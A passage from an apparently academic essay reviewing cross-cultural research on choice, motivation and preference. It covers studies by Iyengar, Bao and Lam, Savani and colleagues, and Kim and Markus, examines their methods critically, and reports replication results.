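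The result for performance also has weaknesses. In each experiment, the researchers assigned one whole class to choose and another to accept a choice made for them. Any other difference between the classes, such as how well they got along with the experimenter or what lesson they had just had, would be mixed up with the effect of choosing. Bao and Lam did adjust for the children's earlier grades in Chinese, and the advantage of choosing remained.

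They also analyzed the scores as if the children were unrelated individuals. Classmates tend to resemble one another, so 29 children from one class provide less information than 29 from different classes. Statisticians usually correct for this by multiplying the variance of a group's average by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of children in the class and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. Suppose *ρ* is .05, an invented figure. In the second study the correction is then 1 + 28 × .05, or 2.4, and the test statistic for the difference in words found falls from a barely significant 2.01 to about 1.3, which is not significant. In the third study it would fall from 3.01 to about 2.05 and only just remain significant. The two experiments agree, which helps a little, but if choosing had no effect, the class that chose would still do better in both one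 time in four.

### Why the two results differ

The children in Hong Kong never did better with a mother's choice than with their own. Even those who felt closest to their mothers were, at best, equally motivated by both. Bao and Lam say their participants differed in this from the Asian-American children. The stronger claim, that a mother's choice can be better than one's own, depends on the study of San Francisco children, and the effect did not appear in the closest follow-up.

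One likely reason is what the experimenters told the children. To make the children well aware of whether they had a choice, Bao and Lam told those in the mother's-choice class that other students had chosen for themselves in the past. They told those who could choose that some earlier students had worked on a puzzle picked by their parents or teachers. The first group thus learned that they were missing out, and the second that they were lucky. Part of the difference between the classes may be disappointment at being treated worse than other children, rather than dislike of a mother's choice.

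The children in Hong Kong were also two or three years older on average, and they worked in their classrooms among friends. Bao and Lam picked the later years of elementary school because parents begin to share control with their children at that age. A girl of ten may be less happy than a girl of seven to let her mother choose, because she feels old enough to decide for herself. Neither experiment followed children as they grew, so this explanation is a guess.

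Bao and Lam had no European American participants, so they could not say whether closeness matters only for Chinese children, and the San Francisco comparison doesn't settle this either. European American children who feel very close to their mothers might also work happily on a task their mothers picked. If so, part of the apparent cultural difference in San Francisco may reflect how many children in each group were that close to their mothers. Culture could still affect how common such closeness is, or whether children think it normal for a mother to be involved in a game.

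### Standing behind what someone else decided

Bao and Lam did not measure internalization in their first three studies. They inferred it because children who felt close to their mothers or teachers remained motivated. In a fourth study, they asked 99 Hong Kong fifth graders from three classes why they did their schoolwork. The children rated how much they agreed with 20 reasons of four kinds, such as "because my homeroom teacher monitors me" (external), "because I want my classmates to think that I am smart" (introjected, or acting to protect one's self-esteem or avoid anxiety), "because it is important to study new things" (identified) and "because it is fun to learn" (intrinsic).

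From these ratings they calculated an index of autonomy:

2 × intrinsic + identified − introjected − 2 × external

Suppose a girl scores 5 for intrinsic reasons, 5 for identified, 3 for introjected and 2 for external. Her index is (2 × 5) + 5 − 3 − (2 × 2), or 8. A boy who scores 2, 4, 4 and 5 on the same reasons has an index of −6, even though both children may hand in every assignment.

Children with a higher autonomy index said that they tried harder and paid more attention in class. This was true whether or not they felt close to their teacher. The effect of autonomy was .42 for the less close children, .38 for the average child and .35 for the closer ones, all significant. In the earlier studies, the effect of choosing had almost vanished among children who felt close to the adult. Bao and Lam conclude that choosing and autonomy differ, and that Chinese children can do without choosing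 more easily than they can do without autonomy.

The distinction is a good one, but the fourth study is weak evidence that it explains the results of the other three. Bao and Lam asked these children about schoolwork in general instead of giving them a task that someone else had chosen, and children who say that learning is fun can be expected to say that they pay attention. The theory explains why closeness made choice less important by linking closeness to autonomy, but the correlation between the two was modest (r = .29). Tripathi (2018) notes that the evidence that claims about supporting people's autonomy apply across cultures comes mostly from self-report surveys, and the fourth study relied entirely on children's self-reports.

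The index also doesn't clearly account for relational preference. A girl might study because she likes making her teacher happy, but Bao and Lam's examples don't include that reason. The closest is wanting to impress classmates, which lowers the score. Whether such reasons should count as autonomous is part of a wider dispute between self-determination theorists and cultural psychologists.

### Which of the four readings fits?

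The Asian-American children did better when they believed their mothers had chosen the task, but this cannot be because the mothers chose what the children liked. The mothers had not chosen, and the children who heard about their mothers worked on the same piles as those who heard about Miss Smith. Outside the laboratory, a match between the parents' choice and the child's taste remains a strong possibility. Mothers did choose the after-school courses in Hong Kong, and they may well have known what their children liked. Similarly, the parents who hope the student will study medicine have watched her grow up and may have formed their hope by noticing what she enjoys.

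A relational preference fits the San Francisco results well. If a child wants to do the anagrams partly because her mother picked them, she will work harder at them than at a stranger's choice, and perhaps harder than at her own. Natsumi's message to her mother sounds like an example of this. A study of schoolchildren by Lepper, Corpus and Iyengar (2005), cited by Bao and Lam, offers some evidence. Chinese students who were more eager to please their teacher tended to have slightly more intrinsic motivation (r = .15), while Caucasian students who were more eager to do so tended to have slightly less (r = −.14). But each correlation accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in intrinsic motivation between students, too little to predict whether a particular student enjoys the work.

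A researcher could test for a relational preference more directly by asking children to rate all six piles, telling them which one their mothers had picked, and asking them to rate the piles again. If a mother's choice changes what her child wants, the child should rate that pile higher the second time. Children might also raise the rating out of loyalty, so the researcher could make the second ratings anonymous.

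Endorsed duty is harder to tell apart from this. Natsumi may have believed that a good daughter does what her mother says, and may have been proud of doing so. Hernandez and Iyengar's remarks about obligation fit this reading. The duty could not have been to obey adults in general, since Miss Smith was an adult and her choices had the opposite effect. The math game fits this reading less well. A child might think she owes her classmates something, but it is hard to see why she would have a duty to play with the icon they picked when the game has already assigned it to her.

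Compliance could also explain the children's effort. A child who thinks the experimenter has spoken to her mother may also think her mother will hear how she did. Natsumi evidently thought a message could reach her mother, and a child who feared a scolding might have worked just as hard. But Iyengar and Lepper claimed that the children had more intrinsic motivation, which goes beyond working hard under supervision. In the math game, the children reported liking mathematics more and preferred harder problems. Fear is an unlikely explanation there, because classmates have little power to punish someone over a game piece.

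Some children in Hong Kong do seem to have merely complied. Those who did not feel close to their mothers did the puzzle they thought their mothers had picked, but many of them said they did not like it.

### Doing well and getting what one wants

Performance on a task is a poor guide to whether a person wanted to do it. People can work hard for reasons that have little to do with enjoyment, though researchers sometimes use effort as a sign of motivation because it is easy to measure. In an experiment by Heine and colleagues that Hernandez and Iyengar describe, Canadian and Japanese participants were told they had succeeded or failed on a bogus creativity test. The experimenter then left each of them alone with a similar task and timed them through a hidden camera. The Canadians worked on it longer if they thought they had succeeded, and the Japanese if they thought they had failed. Hernandez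 and Iyengar suggest that the Japanese participants were trying to correct a shortcoming, which a person can do diligently without liking the task.

Stanford Magazine, in *Planet Cardinal*, quotes Iyengar as saying that under some conditions, having somebody else choose "can help you do better". Her data support this for the Asian-American children, who solved the most anagrams when their mothers chose. The number of anagrams solved doesn't show whether those children also got more of what they wanted, which depends on how they felt about the puzzles and about their mothers' part in the decision.

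People may even want a choice that leaves them worse off. Iyengar describes interviews that she, Simona Botti and Kristina Orfali held with American and French parents whose babies had died after doctors withdrew life support. The doctors had made the decision in France, and the parents had made it in the United States. Up to a year later, the American parents were more likely to express negative emotions, and one described feeling like a participant in an execution. Yet all of the American parents said no when asked whether they would rather have left the decision to the doctors, so their distress did not mean that they preferred the French arrangement. The two groups also differed in their hospitals and in much else, so who made the decision may not fully explain the difference in distress.

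In San Francisco and in Hong Kong, the researchers decided which children would choose and which would work on someone else's choice, without asking the children which they preferred. Letting a child either pick a pile of anagrams herself or ask her mother to pick one would give better evidence of whether she wanted her mother to decide. If she asked her mother, she would be working on a task she hadn't selected, but she would have chosen to let her mother select it.

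## When does an action count as a choice?

A girl who asks her mother to pick her anagrams might not think that she has chosen anything. In *What counts as a choice?*, Savani, Markus and colleagues (2010) found that Americans are, on average, more likely than Indians to call an action a choice, whether the action is their own or someone else's. This matters for inferring preferences from what people do, because a person who doesn't think she was choosing was probably not trying to express a preference.

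### One job, two descriptions

Markus and Kitayama set out the two models of agency, disjoint and conjoint, in a 2003 chapter, *Models of agency*. *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice* (Madan et al., 2020) quotes the chapter's account of disjoint agency, in which people choose their actions freely, "contingent on one's own preferences, goals, intentions" and motives. A person would have acted differently under disjoint agency if her preferences had been different, and under conjoint agency if others' expectations or the duties of her role had been different.

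Suppose the student has qualified as a doctor. She turns down a hospital in the capital and takes a job twenty minutes from her parents. Someone using the disjoint model would say that she compared two offers and decided that living near her family mattered more to her than working at the better hospital. Someone using the conjoint model would say she came home because her parents are getting older and she is their daughter. The second account need not mention the capital, because it implies that she would have come home whatever other offers she had.

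Both descriptions could be accurate without establishing why she went. A daughter who came home because her father threatened to disown her could still say she chose to keep the peace.

The two models may also correspond to different reasons for acting, not just different ways of talking. Markus (2016) reports that Indian employees' decisions to leave a job depend more on their connections with others in the organization, while Americans' depend more on how well the job suits them personally.

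### Counting choices in the United States and India

Most scientists assume that a person makes a choice whenever she has several options and takes one. Krishna Savani questioned this in his doctoral thesis, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), which covers the same line of research. In the simplest study, Americans reported making more choices during the day than Indians did. This could just mean that Americans have more options, for example because they can afford more goods.

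Other studies ruled out that explanation by keeping the actions the same. An experimenter subtly led Americans and Indians through an identical series of actions, and the Americans were again more likely to think they had made choices. In another study, participants watched a video of an actor spending time in an apartment, and the Americans counted more choices than the Indians did. Both groups watched the same actor, so the difference must have come from how they interpreted his or her behavior.

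The researchers also asked about decisions in people's own lives. When a decision was important, Americans were even more likely to call it a choice, and Indians even less likely. This counts against the idea that Indians save the word "choice" for important decisions. It also suggests that the two groups would differ most over decisions like the student's, about a profession or a move back home.

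In a further study, 90 Americans and 128 Indians recalled either personal actions or interpersonal ones, which involved responding to other people, and said whether each was a choice. The Americans described just over 80 percent of each kind as choices. The Indians described 61 percent of the personal actions and 71 percent of the interpersonal ones as choices.

Indians tend to treat interpersonal morality as a duty that comes with one's role, while Americans tend to treat it as a matter of personal choice, according to a research summary in the Association for Psychological Science's *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. This makes the Indian result a little surprising, since one might expect Indians to call fewer of their interpersonal actions choices. A defender of the theory could answer that, under the conjoint model, a good agent responds to others, so people most readily recognize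 those actions as their own.

### Which findings hold up?

*Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many countries, retested the difference between personal and interpersonal actions. The table compares its results with the original ones.

| Sample | Participants | Personal actions called choices | Interpersonal actions called choices |
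|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, original study | 90 | 83% | 82% |
| Indians, original study | 128 | 61% | 71% |
| All university laboratories, replication | 3,506 | 74% | 82% |
| Indian university laboratories, replication | 122 | 63% | 63% |

The gap among Indians disappeared. After adjusting for how important people rated each action, the original gap was 0.65 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.30 to 1.01). The new estimate was 0.03 (−0.11 to 0.18), and the two intervals do not overlap. In the university samples as a whole, people did call interpersonal actions choices slightly more often. If this effect is real, it may be a weak tendency in people generally rather than something specific to India.

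Klein and colleagues' figures fit the original claim about Americans and Indians, though they did not set out to compare the two. Participants in Indian laboratories called 63 percent of their actions choices, well below the figures for the university samples as a whole. This comparison is rough because those samples came from many countries.

Better evidence comes from a 2019 replication by Safin and colleagues, listed in FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an online record of attempts to repeat or recalculate the 2010 results. Indian participants clicked less often than Americans in the "choice" condition but not in a control condition (F(1, 444) = 19.51, p < .0001), and the averages were nearly identical to the original ones. The clicks suggest that this was the video study. In a related experiment that Madan and colleagues describe, some participants pressed a button whenever the actor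 made a choice, and others whenever the actor touched an object. If Safin and colleagues used the same control, the difference was not just due to Indian participants being slower to press buttons.

FORRT also lists a student project that failed to replicate the research. Loomas and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce five of the article's claims from the original data and succeeded with only two, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. There is still reasonable support for the difference between Americans and Indians, but very little for the claim that Indians are especially ready to see responding to others as a choice.

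### Social class within one country

Americans also differ among themselves in how they think about choice. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, summarize experiments that Snibbe and Markus published in 2005. As with the CDs mentioned earlier, middle-class Americans came to like things more once they had chosen them, but working-class Americans did not. Middle-class Americans also reacted badly when someone took the choice away, and Snibbe and Markus did not find this reaction in the working-class group.

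Stephens and colleagues argue that agency in working-class settings may take a different form that is hard to recognize from a middle-class perspective. A psychologist who treats the middle-class response as normal may therefore conclude that working-class people don't care about choice. Stephens and colleagues describe a 2007 paper by Stephens, Markus and Townsend as a first effort to study this form of agency. Madan and colleagues cite that paper to support the idea that people can use choice to strengthen a relationship or meet an expectation. For example, a man might order whatever his brother orders because he enjoys having the same meal. He has made a choice, but it reflects his feelings about his brother more than his feelings about the food.

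Stephens and colleagues then asked people to describe what choice meant to them. Working-class participants mentioned freedom less than middle-class participants did, and mentioned difficulty and unpleasant feelings more. In another study, working-class observers saw a woman, who was secretly working with the researchers, get a shirt. They liked the shirt more if she had accepted it from someone else than if she had chosen it herself.

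A lack of money could explain some of this. People who are short of money often have to choose between bad options, such as paying the rent late or leaving the car unrepaired, and may dislike choosing for that reason. But this wouldn't easily explain the result with the shirt, since the observers weren't spending money or making a decision.

*Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?* (Markus and Schwartz, 2010) points out that almost all research on choice has studied university-educated people, so what looks like an American view of choice may be mainly a middle-class one. Shepard (2016) cites studies in which people in different cultures connected choice with freedom and responsibility. These findings are compatible, because people in Mumbai and Chicago might agree that someone who chooses freely is responsible for the result but disagree about which of her actions were choices.

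### What happens when people think in terms of choice

Experimenters have also tried changing how people think about their actions. In a common method, one group lists choices they made the day before and another lists things they did. Neither group has to make a real decision, so any difference between them should come from thinking of actions as choices.

*The salience of choice fuels independence* (2021) reports four studies with 1,288 people in the United States, Singapore and India. Singaporean students who had recalled choices represented themselves as larger than their peers. They were also quicker to recognize words related to independence, but not words related to interdependence. Americans who had recalled choices rated themselves as physically stronger. In all three countries, people said they would be more likely to express their opinions in an organization that emphasized choice,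 and would prefer to work in one.

If these results hold, cultural models of agency affect how people see their choices, and frequent talk of choice may in turn make people feel more independent. But listing yesterday's choices is a brief exercise, like counting pronouns, and the pronoun experiment did not replicate well. The questions about organizations have a different weakness, because an employer who emphasizes choice may just sound pleasant.

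Thinking about choice can also change how people judge others. Savani, Stephens and Markus (2011) found that it made people more inclined to blame victims and reduced their empathy for the disadvantaged, though it did not reduce empathy among Indians. Madan and colleagues write that, among women who had left work to look after their children, those who thought of leaving as their own choice less often saw that discrimination by employers contributes to inequality between men and women. This was a correlation, and the belief may have come first, since a woman who doubts that employers discriminate has less reason to feel that they pushed her out. But if calling her departure a choice makes a woman overlook the pressure she was under, a researcher who asks her about it may mistake compliance for preference.

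### Can an action reveal a preference if nobody saw it as a choice?

An economist who infers preferences from conduct first has to decide what the person was choosing between. If a young doctor is offered one job in the capital and another near her parents, and takes the one near her parents, the economist infers that she preferred it. But if the doctor never thought of the job in the capital as something she might do, she did not compare the two, and it is doubtful that she meant to express a preference by going home.

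People may fairly often do things they don't consider choices. In the original study of personal and interpersonal actions, Indians said that about a third of the actions they recalled were not choices, compared with about a sixth for Americans. By the participants' own account, an analyst who treated every action as a choice would be wrong about twice as often for the Indians as for the Americans.

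A deliberate selection may express no preference. *The influence of the ownership effect on Chinese children's learning performance* describes a distinction between choosing, which gives people a chance to fulfill a preference, and picking, which need not express one. A shopper who takes one of twenty identical tins of tomatoes, for example, is picking.

A defender of revealed preference can reply that an action can reveal a preference whether or not the person calls it a choice. A man may eat the same cereal every morning without thinking of it as a choice, but if his local shop runs out and he drives across town for another box, he evidently prefers that cereal to the others on the shelf. Guala's view of preferences as dispositions to choose supports this reply, because people can have dispositions they have never thought about. The doctor may likewise be disposed to stay near her parents,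 which we would learn if the hospital in the capital doubled its offer and she still refused.

The reply is right that an action can be evidence of a preference that the person didn't mean to express. The research on choice helps this argument, because if people see their actions differently after spending a few minutes recalling choices, what they call an action is a poor guide to why they did it. People can also see a choice where they had none. Madan and colleagues note that some participants given a single option still felt that they had a choice. Similarly, a student whose father threatened to stop paying her fees might sincerely say that she chose medicine.

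But if the doctor refuses the doubled offer, we learn only how determined she is to stay. To tell whether she enjoys her parents' company or dreads what her relatives would say if she left, an observer would also need to know what she likes.

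## Do people choose what they say they like?

In a 2008 study, Savani and colleagues let students in Mumbai and northern California choose among goods they had already rated. Students in both groups usually chose an item they had rated highest, but the Americans did so more often.

### Rating first, choosing afterwards

The researchers first checked that the American and Indian students had preferences to act on. About 90 students in each country rated 72 pictures of everyday goods twice. The Americans took an average of 1.65 seconds per rating and the Indians 1.75, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students in each country agreed with one another enough to rule out random rating. But the Americans gave the same rating both times for only 63 percent of the pictures, and the Indians for only 60 percent.

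Indian students took 4.25 seconds on average to pick the item they liked most from four similar ones, while the Americans took 3.79. To check whether Indians were just slow at comparing four pictures, the researchers asked 59 more Indian students either to choose a pair of shoes for themselves or to point out the pair without laces. Choosing took about 3.8 seconds, and finding the pair without laces took about 2.7. This control is weak, because missing laces are easy for anyone to spot and no Americans did the task.

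In the main comparison, 30 American and 30 Indian students rated 64 pictures and then chose one item from each of 16 sets of four. The Americans chose their top-rated item in 73 percent of the sets and the Indians in 63 percent.

Ties make these percentages hard to interpret. If a student has a single favorite among four items, a random choice will match it 25 percent of the time. But with only four possible ratings, she may give three of the four shirts the same top score, and if the researchers count any of the three as a match, a random choice will succeed 75 percent of the time. A second measure accounts for ties by ranking the items in each set from 1 to 4 and giving tied items their average rank. Random choices would average 2.5. The Americans averaged 2.19 and the Indians 2.36, so the groups still differed, but neither was very far from chance.

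### Five real pens

The next experiment provides much better evidence that participants chose what they said they liked. In it, 49 American and 60 Indian students each rated five black gel pens on six questions, such as how much they liked the ink and the design, and then picked one to keep. Of the Americans, 84 percent took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62 percent of the Indians. The average rank of the chosen pen was 1.27 for the Americans and 1.72 for the Indians, while random choices would have averaged 3.

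With samples this small, the gap of 22 percentage points is uncertain. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 6 to 38 points.

The researchers considered several other explanations for the gap:

- The ratings might have measured Indians' liking less accurately. But the six ratings of each pen agreed with one another equally well in both groups.
- Indians might have liked all five pens about equally, so that it hardly mattered which they took. In fact, their ratings differed more from pen to pen than the Americans' did.
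- Indians might have thought it greedy to take the best pen for ten minutes' work. The researchers asked another 102 Indian students to guess what each pen cost as well. Liking predicted which pen they took, and the guessed price did not. In this sample, 67 percent took their favorite.
- Choosing might matter less to Indians when nobody else is involved. In five further studies, Indian students chose with a friend beside them, chose for a friend, or first thought about other people. None of this detectably changed how often they chose what they had rated highest.

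The first of these answers is incomplete, because six ratings made within a minute of each other can agree very well even if the person changes their mind a minute later. The students who rated pictures twice changed about two ratings in five, so in both countries some of the choices that didn't match what people said they liked were probably noise.

### When the experimenter takes the pen away

The researchers then asked whether people want their choices to express their preferences. They had 68 American and 97 Indian students each pick a pen. Some students kept the pen they picked. The experimenter apologized to the others, said their pen was the last of its kind, and gave them a different one. The Americans liked their pens less if they had received a replacement, while the Indians liked theirs about equally either way. The experimenters passed for fellow students, so deference to authority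 probably doesn't explain the result.

A gentler version of the experiment included 59 American and 47 Indian students. Some chose a pen, and others were told, "Here, I choose this pen for you." Again, only the Americans liked the assigned pens less.

Savani and colleagues concluded that Americans are more motivated to express their preferences by choosing. But, as with the anagrams, the students who lost their choice usually got another participant's pick, which probably suited them less than their own. If Americans pick their favorite more often than Indians do, they lose more when they can't keep what they picked, even if they don't care about choosing as such. To separate the effect of losing a choice from the effect of getting a less suitable pen, an experimenter would have to assign some students the pen they had rated highest.

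Because of a clerical error in the first of these experiments, the Americans rated their pens on a seven-point scale and the Indians on a four-point one, so the researchers had to convert the American scores. The error is less worrying because the second experiment used the same scale for both groups.

### The same norm in both countries

The 2008 experiments did not show why Indians were less likely to choose what they liked. Indians might hold a different injunctive norm, believing that others disapprove of people who choose purely by liking. Or both groups might hold the same norm, and Indians might be keener to follow it. Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues (2015) argued for the second explanation in *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self*.

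In the first experiment, 98 Americans and 90 Indians on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, read about a young professional called Rita. Some read that she chooses clothes, food and music only by what she likes. Others read that she also considers what is practical and how people would view her choices. Participants judged how favorably most people in their society would see her, from 1 to 7. Rita averaged 5.54 when she considered only what she liked and 6.00 when she also considered practicality and others' views (p = .008). The difference was about the same in both countries.

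The researchers describe this as a norm against choosing on liking alone, but both scores are well above the midpoint of 4. Participants thought most people would approve of either Rita, though slightly more of the second. The second Rita also sounds more thoughtful, which may have raised her score.

In the other three experiments, participants rated goods, went through a procedure meant to affect their concern with norms, and then chose. In the second experiment, they said after each choice whether it had been easy or difficult. Half of them saw drawings of smiling eyes under the word "easy" and frowning eyes under "difficult", which the researchers expected to make them feel watched. In the third, participants took a supposed typing test, in which they typed out a paragraph stating that people in their country approve, or disapprove, of choosing by one's own preferences. In the fourth,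 they filled in a questionnaire and received false results showing that their values were very similar to, or very different from, their compatriots'. Earlier research suggested that people who feel too different try to fit in, while those who feel too similar try to stand out.

The table shows how often participants chose an item they had rated highest. The first percentage in each pair is for the condition with less pressure to disregard what they liked. The p-value is for the test of whether Indians and Americans responded differently.

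| Experiment | Participants | Conditions compared | Americans | Indians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53 students at Stanford, 59 in Bangalore | No eyes / eyes | 83.1% / 86.8% | 74.6% / 67.7% | .026 |
| 3 | 234 Americans and 272 Indians online | Told others approve / disapprove of choosing by preference | 74.7% / 75.1% | 70.7% / 64.7% | .035 |
| 4 | 396 Americans and 379 Indians online | Told their values are typical / unusual | 75.6% / 74.1% | 71.5% / 64.9% | .037 |

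The Indian participants shifted by six or seven percentage points each time, and the Americans did not shift reliably. Each person in the online experiments made ten choices, so the average Indian participant changed less than one choice.

The evidence that the two groups responded differently is weaker than three significant results in a row suggest. All three p-values lie between .02 and .04. Whatever the true size of the effect, at most about one experiment in nine would produce a p-value in that range, so three out of three is unusual, although choosing the range after seeing the results exaggerates this. Such clusters can arise when researchers try several analyses or report only the experiments that worked. The shift among Indians, taken alone, is better supported, with p-values of .009 in the third experiment and below .001 in the fourth.

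Pictures of eyes are the most doubtful of the three methods. Psychologists dispute whether they reliably make people behave as if someone were watching. These eyes also smiled or frowned, so participants may have read them as signs of whether choosing should be easy. In one of the 2008 studies, a friend monitored Indian students as they chose, with no detectable effect, and it would be strange if drawn eyes mattered more than a friend who was present. The friend may have had no detectable effect because he or she also watched the students rate the items, and so may have influenced both their ratings and their choices.

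In the typing test, the paragraph approving of preference-based choices also criticized people who say they like one thing and do another. Participants had just told the researchers which shoes they liked, so they may have chosen those shoes to avoid seeming inconsistent. The test also had no neutral paragraph, so we can't tell whether one message raised the Indians' figure or the other lowered it.

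After choosing, participants in the third experiment reported how much they had focused on their own preferences. Indians who had typed the disapproving paragraph reported less focus (5.66 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.09), which suggests that they weren't clicking at random. But the researchers didn't find out what these participants considered instead. They also suggest that norms may change liking itself, and cite experiments by Kwan and colleagues in which people adjusted their preferences toward what they thought others would be familiar with. If so, some Indians may have chosen the shoes they liked best at that moment, even though they had preferred a different pair ten minutes earlier.

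### In Japan, social cues worked the other way

In *Do You Always Choose What You Like?*, subtle social cues made Japanese participants more likely to choose what they liked, but made no such difference to Americans. The students in Bangalore responded in the opposite way to feeling observed, which suggests that Asians in general do not set liking aside in that situation. The researchers had predicted the Japanese result, on the theory that a Japanese person's sense of self becomes active when she has other people in mind, so her choices then reflect something about her.

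Both results can be true, since Indians and Japanese may have different ideas of what onlookers approve of. But a theory that uses the same interdependence to explain a fall in one country and a rise in another needs to predict which will occur where. Until it does, neither result strongly supports a general claim about interdependent cultures.

The Japanese prediction came from older research on how people justify their choices. In the usual experiment, participants rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Americans typically rate the chosen item higher the second time and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this spreading of alternatives and usually explain it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having passed up something good or accepted something flawed. People reduce that discomfort, on this account, by changing what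 they like.

In the four experiments of *Is There Any “Free” Choice?*, Kitayama, Snibbe and colleagues (2004) found this change among European Americans whether or not anything reminded them of other people. Japanese participants showed it only after a questionnaire had made them think of people who mattered to them, or when they could see schematic drawings of faces. Hoshino-Browne and colleagues (2005) found that East Asians also justify choices they make for people important to them, such as friends.

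Kitayama and colleagues argue that people justify a choice when it threatens something their culture values. In their account, a bad choice makes an American doubt her competence even if nobody knows about it, while it worries a Japanese person mainly when others might think less of her. If choosing medicine in front of her family made the student who enrolled in it like it more, how much she likes it a year later would partly be a result of that choice and wouldn't show what she wanted beforehand.

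### Was the liking there all along?

Chen and Risen showed that this kind of experiment can record a change in liking when none has occurred. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, they start from the fact that ratings are imperfect. Suppose a student's true liking for album A is 6.6 and for album B is 7.4, and neither ever changes. Her ratings vary a little around these values, and on the first occasion she happens to give both albums a 7. She will probably choose B, because she likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will tend to come out near 6.6 and 7.4. The usual formula is:

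spread = (change in rating of chosen item) − (change in rating of rejected item)

On average, her spread is (7.4 − 7) − (6.6 − 7), or 0.8. Her choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed, but the experimenter mistakenly concludes that choosing made her like B more and A less.

Chen and Risen tested this by asking some participants to choose only after they had rated everything twice. These participants' ratings still spread apart in the direction of their later choice, which couldn't have caused the change. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though they proved a more limited version. The experiment does not depend on the theorem, and other researchers have replicated its result.

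Psychologists have since used designs that avoid the problem, for example by comparing people who rate, choose and rate again with people who rate twice and then choose. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four such studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, less than half the 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40. Choosing something probably makes people like it a little more, but by less than psychologists thought for fifty years.

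This may not extend to choices about money. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, had British participants choose between two lotteries, one of which was plainly better, so that their choices wouldn't reflect their tastes. Participants were later no more likely to choose the lotteries they had taken than those they had turned down. But people have little to justify after an obvious choice, so this experiment doesn't directly test the dissonance explanation.

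### What the objection does to the cultural comparison

Izuma and Murayama list the comparisons of Japanese and North Americans among the findings that need repeating with a corrected design. If the amount of random variation in ratings or choices differs between Japanese and North American participants, the uncorrected method could produce a cultural difference by itself. The comparison between Japanese participants who saw faces and those who did not is safer if the researchers assigned them at random, since both groups should then be equally inconsistent to begin with.

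However, the faces themselves could increase the false spread in Japan, even if no one justified their choices. In Izuma and Murayama's simulations, the false spread grows as choices follow true liking more closely. Social cues seem to make Japanese participants choose what they like more often. The 2004 results would then look much as they do. Corrected experiments with and without faces, in both countries, would show whether this happened.

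The objection matters less for the pen experiment, because Savani and colleagues compared one set of ratings with one choice and did not claim that liking had changed. But they also assume that ratings measure liking imperfectly. If so, even a person who always took what she liked best would sometimes seem from their figures to have chosen something else.

### Did the students who left their favorite pen lose anything?

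An economist or a value-learning system might infer each student's favorite pen from the one she took. That inference would have been wrong for 16 percent of the Americans and 38 percent of the Indians. Most students in both groups took their favorite pen, but the Indians more often chose for some reason other than measured liking.

Whether the student was worse off depends on what that something was. Savani and colleagues mention unpublished research in which the perceived practicality of goods predicted Indians' choices better than Americans'. A student who chooses a durable pen over the prettiest one has lost nothing, because the six questions didn't cover everything she wanted in a pen. They also mention a study in which Indian women chose different clothes when the researchers brought up the expectations of their friends and family. Coinciding taste can't explain that change, but any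 of the other three readings of the student's career decision could.

Third, they suggest that Indians may sometimes hold back from choosing what they like, because under the conjoint model a good person does not simply act on her desires. They had not tested this. If it is true, the student gives up a pen she likes more but may approve of herself for doing so.

The students in Mumbai who were assigned a pen liked it about as much as those who chose one, which suggests that they lost little by not choosing, at least when only a pen was at stake. On marriage, the researchers cite a 1995 survey in which about half of the Indian respondents, but only 5 percent of the Americans, said they would marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love. That answer alone does not show whether the people who said yes would be giving up a great deal or expected love to follow.

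The pen experiment would have been more useful if the experimenter had let each student exchange her pen later, in private. A student who had wanted her favorite all along could then have gone back for it.

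## Do some cultures prefer fitting in, or is it only the safer course?

A student who leaves her favorite pen when others are present, but would go back for it in private, still likes it. Psychologists disagree about whether this kind of restraint explains why people in different cultures choose different pens. Kim and Markus (1999), in *Deviance or uniqueness, harmony or conformity?*, concluded that East Asians tend to prefer common things and European Americans unusual ones. Their critics think that people in both groups often like the unusual pen, but that people in Japan more often leave it in case taking it offends someone.

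### One green pen among four orange ones

Kim and Markus ran four studies. Two used abstract figures to measure how much East Asians and European Americans liked uniqueness. Another offered people a choice of pens, and the last compared Korean and American magazine advertisements for themes of conformity and uniqueness. In all four, conformity was more favored on the East Asian side and uniqueness on the American side.

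To explain this, Kim and Markus argued that uniqueness suggests freedom and independence in American culture, while conformity suggests connection and harmony in East Asian culture. On their account, people come to like what their culture considers good, so a traveler who takes the common pen is taking the one she wants.

The pen study took place at San Francisco airport with 56 people. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Self Concept and Culture* describes one group as European Americans with American-born parents and the other as Asian Americans who spoke Chinese at home and whose parents were born in China. The researcher offered each traveler a choice of one pen from five as thanks for filling in a short questionnaire. The pens were orange and light green, split either four to one or three to two. Of the European Americans, 74 percent took a pen of the less common color, compared with 24 percent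 of the Asian Americans.

*「文化」をめぐる行動随伴性 (1)*, an article in Japanese by Hasegawa, gives the figures for each split. When the split was four to one, 77 percent of the European Americans and 31 percent of the East Asians took the less common pen, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. When it was three to two, 71 and 15 percent took a less common pen, compared with 40 percent expected by chance. The East Asians' overall figure lies between the two chance rates, so the study gives good evidence that European Americans sought out the unusual color but little evidence that East Asians avoided it.

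*Selecting the special or choosing the common?* (Otterbring, Bhatnagar and Folwarczny, 2022), a much larger replication, asked 729 people online to choose from an imagined set of four orange pens and one green one. Of the 499 participants born in the United States, 62.5 percent picked green, compared with 50 percent of the 230 born in China. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in 1999 (a correlation of .12 instead of .52). The paper suggests that global media and economic growth have made Chinese people keener on uniqueness.

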